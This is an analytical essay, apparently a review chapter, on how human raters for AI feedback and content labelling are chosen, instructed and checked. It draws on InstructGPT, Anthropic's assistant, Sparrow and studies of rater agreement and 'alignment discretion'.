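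The dataset has 2,310 comments, of which 1,110 are general, 600 mention guns and 600 mention abortion. About 750 people took part. In a pilot study 66 per cent of raters were Democrats, so the researchers reserved places for each political group, and every comment received labels from at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six Independents. The researchers could therefore compare each prediction about a group with what its members said about themselves.

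The table below gives Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, between the majority labels of two groups. The "own view" columns show how well one group's personal opinions match those of the target group. The "prediction" columns show how well the same raters guessed the target group's opinions.

| Raters | Target group | Own view, general | Prediction, general | Own view, abortion | Prediction, abortion |
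|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | Democrats | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Democrats | Republicans | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Independents | Republicans | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Republicans | Independents | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Democrats | Independents | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.04 |

On general comments, trying to see things from another group's point of view made almost no improvement. It raised kappa by at most 0.04 and twice lowered it slightly. On abortion, all six predictions matched the target group less well than the raters' own opinions did. Four of those differences mean little because they are between numbers close to zero, but the other two are substantial. Independents and Republicans reacted fairly similarly to the abortion comments, but each group seems to have expected the other to react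 differently.

On guns, even the groups' own views agreed no better than chance, and the predictions did little better. These low figures may overstate the disagreement, because kappa can also fall close to zero when almost all items receive the same label.

Raters who predicted badly could still agree with one another. Republicans and Independents agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.57) when predicting which abortion comments Democrats would find offensive, but neither group's predictions matched the Democrats' own labels better than chance. Weerasooriya and colleagues point out that a moderation team with no Republicans could label what Republicans find offensive consistently and still be wrong. A developer who checked only inter-rater agreement would miss this error.

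Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, analysed the same data to find out whether one group can stand in for another. If it can, a developer needs fewer raters from the group that is harder to recruit. They found that Independents predicted each party's reactions better than the opposing party did. Republicans and Independents each agreed more among themselves when guessing other people's reactions than when giving their own. One possible reason is that people who differ in their own opinions still share a stereotype of the other side.

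Prediction questions may be more useful when raters also give their own view. Pandita and colleagues compare their approach to Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004 to encourage honest answers. In Prelec's method, each person gives an opinion and estimates how the whole group will answer. Pandita and colleagues add that this method works less well for subjective posts because it assumes a single truth.

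Raters can struggle to predict what even one well-known person would prefer. In *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025), raters read pairs of chatbot answers and chose the one they thought an assigned celebrity would prefer. According to the instructions, Donald Trump might prefer an answer about alternative treatments for COVID-19 to one that recommends vaccination, because he had mentioned such treatments at a White House briefing. A rater who follows this reasoning acts purely as a delegate and has to choose the answer about alternative treatments even if they believe the other one is right.

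The researchers described the task as ambiguous and thought some raters lacked the background knowledge for it. Many raters said they felt lost when comparing long answers. If both answers seemed similar, the instructions allowed raters to pick the one they thought was better in general. Some labels are therefore guesses about a celebrity and others are the rater's own opinion of quality, and it is impossible to tell which from the label alone.

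### Experiments on feedback for AI systems

Few controlled experiments seem to have changed only the instructions given to people who compare chatbot answers, even among studies from 2025 and 2026. The closest is *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), which changed the question people were asked but used a simple driving game instead of chatbot answers.

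In the game, a car loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal. Raters compare two short stretches of driving. RLHF usually assumes that people prefer the stretch with the higher total score, but they might prefer the one with better decisions. The researchers measure the quality of decisions by regret, the total of how much worse each move was than the best one available.

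Suppose one car drives three squares away from the goal and collects three coins, while another drives three squares towards the goal and collects none. The first car scores 0 in total and the second scores −3, so a rater who goes by the total prefers the first. But the first car has to drive back, which loses it more points than the coins earned, so a rater who goes by regret prefers the second. If the algorithm assumes one standard and the rater uses the other, it will learn the wrong rewards.

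Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways to get raters to use the standard that the algorithm assumed. Showing people the relevant numbers and training them in the standard both worked well in the game. But in a follow-up with a new task, the training did not carry over for one of the standards, perhaps because it tired people out. Changing only the question moved choices in the intended direction, but the effect was statistically significant only for some standards and settings. On this evidence, rewriting the question influences raters, but less than training does. This is roughly consistent with Röttger's control group, whose raters had a new question but little guidance.

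The result may not carry over to chatbots. Most chatbot training treats an answer as a single step, and the researchers note that the rival standards largely coincide in that case. They expect their methods to be more useful for tasks with many steps.

Treiman and colleagues found that people often adjust their ratings when they believe the ratings will shape a learning system. Some override their own judgement to teach the system norms they consider desirable. Even a sentence about what the labels are for could therefore make a rater who was only reporting a preference act more like a trustee.

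Recent studies of chatbot answers often use only one wording of the task. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, 87 people compared pairs of answers and chose the one they would prefer to receive. The instructions did not suggest that a more personal answer was better. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later. They chose the same answer in 73.9 per cent of cases if their original preference had been strong, and in 58.6 per cent if it had been slight. An experiment on wording would have to distinguish the effect of the wording from changes of this size, which happen even when the question stays the same.

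### What each question asks the rater to be

Suppose a chatbot writes a wedding toast with a joke about the groom's divorce. A developer who wants feedback on it could ask raters "Do you prefer this toast to the other one?", "Does this toast break our rule against demeaning jokes?" or "Would most people object to this toast?"

Raters answer the question about preference as survey respondents, so it matters a good deal who they are. Divorced people, for instance, may react to the joke differently from everyone else. Bhandari (2023), in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, argues that developers should consider raters' identities and experiences when they want diverse opinions, but can hire almost anybody when a precise codebook has removed most of the subjectivity.

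A rater who is asked about the rule acts as a delegate of whoever wrote it. The rater needs to know what counts as demeaning, and the results from Röttger's control group suggest that a one-line definition will not be enough. By Bhandari's argument, the developer could then hire anyone who can follow the guidelines. But if people use their own judgement about how leniently to apply a rule, as they seem to have done with school meals and pets, it still matters who the raters are. A rater who lets every borderline joke pass will produce different labels from one who does not, even if both have read the same guidelines.

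Raters who answer the question about most people are reporting on the public, but they have to guess whether "most people" means wedding guests, the chatbot's users or the whole country.

A developer could avoid the guessing by asking raters whether they themselves object to the toast. With 100 randomly chosen people, the share who object would usually be within about 10 percentage points of the share in the whole population. If the same 100 people instead guess what most people think, they may all rely on the same mistaken stereotype, and hiring another thousand raters would not correct it.

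## How raters are recruited, trained and checked

Developers also influence the labels by choosing who rates and whose ratings to keep. In two projects from early 2022, OpenAI hired people who agreed with its researchers, while Anthropic mostly let its raters decide what the words in the task meant. The models from these projects are obsolete, but both companies described their raters in more detail than most developers at the time.

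### Raters who agree with the researchers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to work on InstructGPT, through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe a screening test with four parts:

- Candidates flagged sensitive text, meaning anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and the researchers measured how often the flags matched their own.
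- Candidates ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers measured how well the rankings matched theirs.
- Candidates wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7.
- Candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech. OpenAI asked this because it could not legally hire people by demographic group.

The researchers made the final choice subjectively, with soft cut-offs of 75 per cent agreement and a score of 6 out of 7. The agreement cut-off is more demanding than it looks, because researchers on an earlier project on summaries had agreed with one another only 73 per cent of the time. The tasks differed, but a successful candidate for InstructGPT may have agreed with the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other.

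After hiring the raters, OpenAI trained them, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. It kept the team small partly to make close communication easier. The researchers rewrote the instructions as they worked out what they wanted to measure. For the training data, they told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations they reversed the order, because they cared more about truthfulness and harmlessness. A rater acting as a delegate can follow either ranking without changing their own opinions.

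Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They also named other influences, including the raters and the customers whose prompts the raters saw. Those customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees.

One of InstructGPT's faults may have come from the instructions given to its raters. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, then listed the factors involved. The researchers thought the pumpkin would probably just explode. They suspected that the model hedged too much because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows. If so, the raters had done what they were told, and checking more strictly that they followed the instructions would not have helped.

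### Raters who interpret the task themselves

Anthropic wanted to test its training methods on an assistant that was helpful and harmless, and for the most part it let raters "interpret these concepts as they see fit" (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In one task, raters asked the model for help and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of the two.

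Anthropic recruited mainly through Amazon Mechanical Turk, from US workers with the "Masters" qualification, which the platform awards for reliable past work. It then judged the most prolific workers by how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were. The researchers conjectured that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also be better judges of the model's replies. They banned a few people for very poor work but did not filter anyone by agreement.

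Anthropic gave the raters some guidance. It told them that "lying isn't helpful" and discussed difficult cases with about 30 selected workers on Slack, a workplace chat service. But it did not expect raters to check many facts, and they often preferred replies that contained dead web links. A few test pairs with a broken link in one reply would have quickly revealed this problem, so Anthropic's approach had a drawback even for a developer that wants raters to think for themselves.

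The researchers later labelled about 320 of the comparisons themselves and agreed with the raters about 63 per cent of the time, which they called poor. This figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's, because the companies measured different things. The last column of this table corrects roughly for chance, assuming that two people choosing at random between two answers agree half the time.

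| Who agreed with whom | Project | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened raters with each other | InstructGPT | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| Unscreened raters with each other | InstructGPT | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Researchers with each other | Earlier project on summaries | 73% | 0.46 |
| Researchers with raters | Anthropic | 63% | 0.26 |

OpenAI's test and Anthropic's 63 per cent figure both measured how far raters agreed with the researchers. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) mistakenly says that OpenAI selected raters for agreeing with each other, and treats Anthropic's figure as agreement among its raters. The difference matters because raters can agree closely with one another but reject the developer's view, which would make them poor delegates.

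In the table, OpenAI's unscreened raters, who came from the same vendors as the screened raters but produced no training data, agreed with each other slightly more often than the screened raters did. So there is no sign that screening made raters more consistent with one another, though it may have brought their judgements closer to the researchers'.

Anthropic's raters and researchers probably differed less in their values than their 63 per cent agreement rate suggests. The largest reward model trained on the raters' choices agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did. This could happen if some of the disagreement came from haste or passing whims, which, unlike a systematic difference in values, partly cancel out when a model learns from many labels.

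### How few people did the rating

About 20 people produced roughly 80 per cent of Anthropic's data, according to Bai and colleagues. In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) reviewed 50 papers on training language models with human feedback and found similar concentration elsewhere. Five people gave half of the feedback for OpenAI's WebGPT, which answered questions by searching the web. Most of the projects reviewed employed fewer than 100 people.

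Anthropic's datasets eventually held about 162,000 comparisons. If the 20 most prolific raters made 80 per cent of them, each made about 6,500 on average, or 4 per cent of the total. If 1,000 people had shared the work equally, each would have contributed 0.1 per cent. A prolific rater who disliked sympathy from machines would therefore have had 40 times as much influence on the reward model as one of the 1,000.

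The way raters are paid can give the most say to those who work fastest and longest, even if nobody intends it. Mechanical Turk pays by the task, which encouraged quick conversations, while Upwork let Anthropic pay by the hour. Mechanical Turk workers also tended to take on more work. The selected group had about as many people from each platform, but those from Mechanical Turk supplied 80 to 85 per cent of its comparisons in a typical week.

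Relying on a few raters does little harm if they are meant to be delegates. Twenty well-trained people who apply the same guidelines may even do better than a thousand who have skimmed them. Relying on so few is a much bigger problem for Anthropic's approach. Bai and colleagues hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for less checking, but crowds tend to be wise when many people make independent mistakes. Twenty is a small crowd, and some of these raters discussed hard cases together, so their mistakes may not have been independent.

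OpenAI's experiments offer some evidence that a small pool of raters can at least represent similar raters. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the excluded group 69.6 per cent of the time, against 72.4 per cent for the groups used in training. But all five groups had passed the same screening test, so the small gap is weak evidence of how well the models would have predicted ordinary users' choices.

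### Asking about one rule at a time

DeepMind took a third approach later in 2022 with Sparrow, a chatbot that could look up outside information. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes how the company broke its goals for the chatbot down into detailed rules. Raters said which replies they preferred and separately judged whether a reply had broken a particular rule, such as "Do not offer financial advice". DeepMind then trained one reward model on preferences and another on rule violations. The finished chatbot broke the rules 8 per cent of the time when people tried to make it do so.

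OpenAI had moved in the same direction on a smaller scale. It first asked raters whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required them to speculate too much about how someone might use the answer. It then asked narrower questions, such as whether the answer denigrated a protected class or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

Narrow questions give raters fewer standards to apply at once. They also make it easier to see who set the standard, since DeepMind chose the rule about financial advice and the rater only decided whether it applied. But raters still have to interpret the rule, for example by deciding whether a reply that explains what a pension is counts as financial advice. In experiments by Balagopalan and colleagues, people found fewer violations when they judged directly whether a rule was broken than when they only described the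 facts. A violation rate such as Sparrow's depends partly on how lenient the raters were.

Coyne classes Sparrow under the evidence model because breaking a rule sounds like an objective matter. This seems at most half right. Sparrow divided the work as he describes for Constitutional AI, but with human raters in place of the language model. The raters supplied evidence about whether a reply broke DeepMind's rules, while DeepMind's judgement still determined what the chatbot should avoid.

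### What each check rewards

Surveys of the field usually treat checking raters as quality control. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes two common measures: agreement among raters, meant to ensure consistency, and agreement with experts, which developers use to decide whom to keep. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) also lists education and good English as requirements, with Sparrow as an example, and presents OpenAI's screening as a remedy for mismatches between what researchers intend and what raters do. This approach treats a rater's disagreement as noise, which is reasonable if the rater's job is to carry out the researchers' intentions, but it assumes without argument that this is the job.

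Gold labels are the most direct way to enforce the delegate's role. A developer can mix pairs it has already labelled into the ordinary work, and stop giving work to raters who disagree with those labels too often. Raters who want to stay then have a reason to predict how the developer would label each pair, so Coyne regards a test against the designers' own labels as a clear sign of the extension model.

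Agreement scores look more neutral because they involve no official answer. Coyne thinks they suit both extension and evidence about facts, because each gives raters one standard to converge on. If nine pharmacists approve a dose and a tenth rejects it, the developer has a reason to check the tenth's work. It should do so before dismissing anyone, because the tenth may be the only one who noticed that the patient is a child.

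Neither check suits a request for personal views. Suppose a developer draws 100 people at random and asks whether they prefer warm or blunt answers. Seventy always choose the warm answer and 30 always choose the blunt one. The developer's gold labels all favour warmth, and it keeps only people who match them at least 75 per cent of the time. It therefore dismisses all 30 people who prefer blunt answers, and the remaining labels all favour warmth.

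The developer would get the same result without gold labels if it dropped everyone who agreed with the others less than half the time. Each person who prefers warmth agrees with 69 of the other 99, while each person who prefers bluntness agrees with only 29. The 30 people who prefer bluntness would be dropped only because they are in the minority.

The reward model cannot recover the information that the check removed. With all 100 people, its best fit puts the warm answer's reward about 0.85 above the blunt one's. With the 70 who are left, there is no best fit, because a larger gap always predicts unanimous labels slightly better. Only other limits on training stop the gap from growing. Real people are less consistent than these, so a real check would remove only some of the minority. But it would still push the labels in the same direction, and the developer could then truthfully report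 high agreement.

Developers still need to catch people who click at random. They can include a few pairs in which one answer responds to a different prompt. These pairs also have gold labels, but they test attention, since almost nobody who reads both answers would prefer the irrelevant one. Developers can also judge something other than the labels, as Anthropic did when it looked at how its raters wrote. This doesn't penalise raters for unusual choices, but it may favour fluent writers, whose taste in chatbot prose may differ from other people's.

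Checking raters against experts works best when the question has an answer that experts know. DeepMind's GopherCite, which supported its answers with quotations, relied on what Lodoen and Orchard call a "super group" of raters who agreed closely with experts. Judging whether a quotation supports a claim mostly takes careful reading, so agreement with experts is good evidence that a rater can do it. On matters of taste, such as humour, it would be poor evidence that the rater's opinion should count for more than anyone else's.

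A developer may therefore need different raters and checks for different parts of one answer. In a reply about medicine, pharmacists could check the dose against gold labels set by other pharmacists, and trained contractors could check the tone against the developer's style guide. To learn whether a joke in the reply offends people, the developer needs a cross-section of the public, and it should keep raters who disagree with the others.

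### Three ways to get the roles wrong

Coyne uses the 2022 projects to illustrate three design faults in rating projects. Self-defeat occurs when some features of a project undermine others. Fragmentation occurs when unclear instructions leave raters to follow different standards. Misattribution occurs when a developer's public account of the process does not match what the developer did.

Coyne's first example of self-defeat is InstructGPT. OpenAI wanted raters who would reproduce its researchers' judgement, but it also tested how well they flagged sensitive speech and asked which groups' sensitivities they understood. Coyne thinks these parts of the test belong to the evidence model and don't fit with the rest. The flagging test is a weak example, because the researchers scored it by agreement with their own flags, as the extension model recommends.

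The question about groups fits Ouyang and colleagues' stated aim of finding raters who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. Coyne himself allows designers to combine extension with evidence when they want to track somebody else's view, and this seems to be such a case. The trouble is that the question conflicts with the flagging test. Suppose a candidate from the Philippines recognises an insult that the researchers in San Francisco have missed. The candidate gains credit for this kind of knowledge in the self-assessment but loses marks for using it in the flagging test. So the charge of self-defeat is fair, although the fault is in how OpenAI scored the test rather than in what it asked.

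Coyne's second example is the Slack channel where Anthropic discussed hard cases with its raters. Anthropic thereby mixed its judgement into theirs, though Coyne concedes that this may have been necessary in practice. How much it mattered depends on what the researchers wrote. Explaining a confusing task would have barely affected the raters' independence, but telling them which reply was better would have made them delegates on the cases where their own judgement was most valuable.

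The charge also assumes that Anthropic had an aim that the discussions could undermine. Coyne infers this aim from Anthropic's preference for articulate raters and its hopes for the wisdom of the crowd. But the researchers said that their main goal was to find out whether their training methods worked. For that, they mostly needed labels that a model could learn from, so a mixture of standards matters less. It would matter much more if a company used the same data to claim that its assistant reflected independent human judgement.

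As an example of fragmentation, Coyne quotes OpenAI's instruction to make sure that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Taken alone, this could mean applying company policy, community standards or the rater's own sense of the words. But it comes from a long document that defines each word with examples and explains what to do when the three conflict. For most tasks, raters were to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness, unless one answer was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medicine or law.

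The rest of the document does support Coyne in another way. It tells raters to infer the user's intention from the prompt and follow it, then to rank the answers by OpenAI's priorities. In borderline cases, it tells them to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant themselves. Within one task, a rater may therefore apply the user's intention, then OpenAI's priorities, then their own preference. The order is clear enough to follow, but the finished label doesn't show which standard decided it.

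OpenAI also gave its raters a voluntary, anonymous survey, and all 19 who answered agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. This is evidence against Coyne's prediction that raters would be unclear about their role, but it is not decisive, because people can each find an instruction clear and still read it differently. Röttger's control group, which had only a one-sentence definition of hate speech, might well have said its task was clear too.

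Coyne suggests that fragmentation may partly explain why agreement between raters is often low, but it probably isn't the main reason for InstructGPT's 73 per cent agreement rate. Researchers on the earlier summaries project agreed with each other at almost the same rate, though they presumably knew what they were looking for. Many pairs of answers may be so close in quality that people applying the same clear standard would still disagree.

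Coyne finds misattribution particularly troubling because it can hide who is responsible. He compares it to "agency laundering", a term the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham use for a similar evasion. A company that says it deferred to experts or to the public seems to share the blame with them for what its system does. If it chose those people because they agreed with it and overruled them when they didn't, it still bears nearly all of the responsibility.

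This describes a real danger well, but neither of the 2022 papers is a good example of it. Ouyang and colleagues said outright that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and denied that their raters or customers were necessarily the right source of preferences. Bai and colleagues published the details that weaken their appeal to the crowd, including the share of the work that 20 people did. The phrase "human preferences", which researchers routinely use, is more misleading than either paper. A reader who sees only this phrase could easily imagine a large public survey rather than 40 contractors who had passed a test.

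### What companies disclose and what raters report

Outsiders can make these criticisms only when they know how a developer chose and checked its raters. Kirk and colleagues found solid documentation in only nine of the 50 papers they reviewed. InstructGPT, Anthropic's assistant and Sparrow were among the nine, so the examples that critics discuss most are probably better documented than the typical project.

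Without such details, it is easy to generalise wrongly about raters. Kirk and colleagues describe the raters in their review as overwhelmingly US-based English speakers between 25 and 34 with master's degrees. But in OpenAI's survey of its InstructGPT raters, only 17 per cent of respondents were American, while 22 per cent were Filipino and another 22 per cent Bangladeshi, and 37 per cent had a master's degree. It would therefore be wrong to assume that InstructGPT reflected American tastes because its raters were American, though the researchers' influence might have led to a similar result.

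Nearly everything in these papers is the companies' own account. Anthropic says it tried to pay all its raters well above California's minimum wage, and that it raised pay for some tasks after workers pointed out that a slower model made the work take longer. OpenAI's survey comes closer to the raters' own testimony. Of the 19 respondents, 17 agreed that the pay was fair and two were neutral. Six found the work repetitive. But OpenAI, which paid the raters, ran the survey itself, and about half of the team did not answer.

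The survey also did not ask how often raters had ranked an answer first when they thought it was worse, which would have revealed the most about their role. OpenAI asked instead whether the work was clear, enjoyable, repetitive and fairly paid, and whether people were glad to have done it. A high number would have shown that the raters were acting as delegates against their own judgement. A low number could have meant either that they were free to use their own judgement or that the screening had selected people who already agreed with OpenAI.

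Ordinary users who choose between two replies in an app have passed no screening test and read no guidelines. Lodoen and Orchard presume that OpenAI trains later reward models on such choices in ChatGPT. A user knows what they wanted from the answer, which InstructGPT's raters had to guess from the prompt. But the developer can't easily tell an unusual preference from a careless click, and users who answer may differ from those who ignore the question.

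## What raters decide when the guidelines give no answer

Even raters who have passed a test and studied the developer's guidelines sometimes have to use their own judgement. Röttger and colleagues think that, in practice, guidelines can only approximate the ideal of settling every possible case. Extensive legal definitions of hate speech still leave some room for interpretation, and guidelines for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021 ran to 300 pages. So a rater who wants to act purely as the developer's delegate will have to decide some cases without instructions.

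### Gaps, vague words and conflicts

Some guidelines tell raters which answers are acceptable, but not which of two acceptable answers is better. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, found an example in OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. A user in a dangerous situation asked how to build tools for self-defence, and five OpenAI models all refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some also suggested safer forms of protection. AI judges found that every answer complied with the spec. A rater would probably prefer a refusal that included suggestions, but would be relying on their own judgement rather than the spec.

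Other guidelines use words that people can reasonably read in different ways. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that "minimize harm" may cover only physical injury or also hurt feelings and damaged reputations. The researchers adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and asked five language models whether replies in real conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

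That is less disagreement than it sounds, because a different verdict from just one model is enough for a conversation to count. If each model independently gave an unusual verdict 13 per cent of the time, about half of all conversations would have at least one. But for the rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the models disagreed in over 85 per cent of conversations. Again assuming independence, each model would have to give an unusual verdict nearly a third of the time to produce that much disagreement.

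Rules can also be clear individually but impossible to follow together. Under the Model Spec, models should assume that users have good intentions, but they should also restrict help that could be dangerous. Zhang and colleagues found requests that the spec doesn't list as forbidden and that could serve either legitimate research or a harmful purpose. Answering such a request may break the safety rules, but refusing it fails to assume good intentions. A rater comparing the two replies has to decide which failure is worse.

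### Judging one principle at a time

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call this room for decision "alignment discretion" and propose a way to measure it. In their main example, a user feels tired, has trouble concentrating and asks why. The developer has three principles: be accurate, refer people to experts, and reduce patients' anxiety. The possible answers include these:

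- Alarming: go to a doctor now, because it may be depression, diabetes or even a brain tumour.
- Gentle: please go to a doctor, who will surely make you feel better quickly.
- Soothing: you are certainly healthy, so relax and get enough sleep.

A rater who puts accuracy first can choose the alarming answer, since the other two contain assurances that nobody can know to be true. A rater who cares most about anxiety can choose the soothing one. A rater who puts referral first and anxiety second will choose the gentle one. All three have followed the developer's principles, which the developer never ranked.

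To measure discretion, Buyl and colleagues first ask which of two answers each principle favours on its own, if either. They then sort the pairs of answers by whether the principles agree. The table shows both steps for the alarming and soothing answers and for two simpler pairs.

| Pair of answers | Accuracy | Referral | Anxiety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming or soothing | Alarming | Alarming | Soothing | Conflict |
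| "Please see a doctor" or "You have a brain tumour" | First | First | First | Consensus |
| "Please see a doctor" or "Please visit a doctor" | Neither | Neither | Neither | Indifference |

When principles conflict, the rater has to decide which matters more. When no principle favours either answer, the rater is free to choose. According to Buyl and colleagues, the rater has no discretion when there is a consensus, meaning that at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other.

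They call it "discretion arbitrariness" when a rater goes against a consensus:

arbitrariness = (consensus pairs where the rater chose the other answer) / (consensus pairs where the rater had a preference)

For conflicts, they measure the "supremacy" of one principle, c, over another, d:

supremacy of c over d = (conflicts between c and d where the rater chose c's answer) / (conflicts between c and d where the rater had a preference)

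They then give each principle a weight, w, such that the differences between weights predict these shares as closely as possible:

supremacy of c over d ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−(w_c − w_d)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with principles in place of answers and weights in place of rewards.

The last measure, "discretion discrepancy", compares two raters' rankings of the principles. Leaving ties aside, it is the share of all pairs of principles that they rank in opposite orders. It is 0 per cent for identical rankings, 100 per cent for reversed rankings, and around 50 per cent for unrelated rankings.

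### How often raters went against the principles

Buyl and colleagues applied these measures to two public datasets. They took 2,354 pairs from the harmlessness part of hh-rlhf, an early Anthropic dataset, and 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF, whose raters judged helpfulness and safety separately and used 19 categories of harm.

Neither dataset came with a full list of principles, so the researchers used the 21 seed statements from Collective Constitutional AI, a project in which about 1,000 US adults proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot. In short form, these statements include "be helpful", "reject cruelty" and "support democracy". The researchers then used OpenAI's model GPT-4o to judge which answer in each pair fitted each principle better.

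The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 per cent of pairs. In the rest, they either agreed or none of them favoured either response. Each principle favoured neither response in more than half of the pairs. The table shows how often raters and models went against a consensus among the principles, and how far the models' rankings of the principles differed from the human raters' ranking.

| Who chose | Against consensus, hh-rlhf | Against consensus, PKU | Discrepancy, hh-rlhf | Discrepancy, PKU |
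|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Llama-3 reward model | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral reward model | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 before RLHF | 66.1% | 48.2% | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3 after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral before RLHF | 8.0% | 58.7% | 39.1% | 42.3% |
| Mistral after RLHF | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
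| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

A coin toss would go against the consensus half the time, so a rate of 28.9 per cent is high. The reward models trained on the hh-rlhf labels went against the consensus less often than the raters who produced those labels, perhaps because some of the raters' choices were random mistakes.

When principles conflicted in hh-rlhf, raters most often sided with rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, though they sometimes decided against even these. They sided least often with helpfulness, obedience and free speech, as one would expect in data about avoiding harm.

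The reward models reproduced the raters' priorities fairly well. A discrepancy of 14.3 per cent means that about 30 of the 210 possible pairs of the 21 principles were in the wrong order. The language models trained with those reward models did much worse. Llama-3's discrepancy on hh-rlhf was 69.0 per cent before RLHF and 71.2 per cent after, a difference well within the margin of error. Buyl and colleagues conclude that RLHF may not be enough to pass raters' priorities on to the finished system.

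The result may also come from how the researchers measured the language models' priorities. They showed the models two answers and asked which was better, but RLHF trains a model to write answers, not to compare them. Llama-3 could have learned to write replies that the raters would like without getting better at choosing between replies it didn't write. Both trained models were also small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The result is therefore better evidence about using such models as judges than about how they answer users.

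### Whether those choices were arbitrary

Anthropic's raters never saw the 21 principles and, as Buyl and colleagues themselves note, mostly relied on their own intuitions. They were therefore closer to instructed trustees than to disobedient delegates, and it seems unfair to call their choices arbitrary for departing from a list that someone else applied later.

The PKU results also suggest that the measure depends on what raters were judging. Raters went against the consensus in 14.0 per cent of pairs when they judged safety, but in 20.0 per cent when they judged helpfulness. If most of the relevant principles concern harm, a rater who correctly marks the more helpful answer will sometimes go against those principles.

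The consensus comes from GPT-4o's reading of the principles, which is open to dispute. In one hh-rlhf conversation, a user asked whether people were still trying to convict Donald Trump for inciting a riot. One reply said that the question was too broad to answer, and GPT-4o judged that the principle against conspiracy theories favoured this reply. GPT-4o's rate of disagreement with the consensus is under 1 per cent, but this mostly shows that it agrees with itself. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether an answer fits even a single principle can require discretion.

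The researchers take their idea of arbitrary power partly from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who holds that power under the rule of law should be predictable and fair. But a rater can depart from the consensus predictably. For example, a rater who always prefers replies that ask the user a question will go against many of the 21 principles. The researchers could have tested predictability by showing raters the same pairs twice, and could have given some raters the principles to see whether they departed from the consensus less often. Without such tests, "departure from an outside standard" would be a more accurate name for what they measured.

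Their underlying worry still seems right. A developer that doesn't know which standard its raters used can't know what it is training its model to do, however consistent the raters' choices were.

### Raters compared with judges

Buyl and colleagues compare raters to judges, who also have to apply general words to cases nobody foresaw. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought legal rules sometimes don't settle a case, and a judge then has to make a choice the law doesn't dictate. Ronald Dworkin disagreed. He thought legal principles still bind judges in such cases. Principles have more or less weight, whereas a rule either applies or doesn't.

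Each view fits some ratings. In the self-defence example, the developer presumably wants its model to be useful within the limits of safety, so a rater who preferred the bare refusal would be wrong even though no rule covers the choice. This is close to Dworkin's view. In the health example, the principles are listed without relative weights, so a rater who gives anxiety more weight than accuracy is making a small piece of policy for the developer, much as Hart thought judges sometimes make law.

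Raters are less like judges in what happens after they decide. Judges usually explain their rulings, later courts follow them, and a higher court can overturn them. A preference label comes without reasons, does not bind the next rater, and cannot be appealed. He and colleagues add that US courts can strike down a law that is too vague to guide people's behaviour, whereas a rater who finds a guideline too vague still has to label the pair. Some projects have partial substitutes, such as the shared chat room where InstructGPT's raters could ask the researchers questions.

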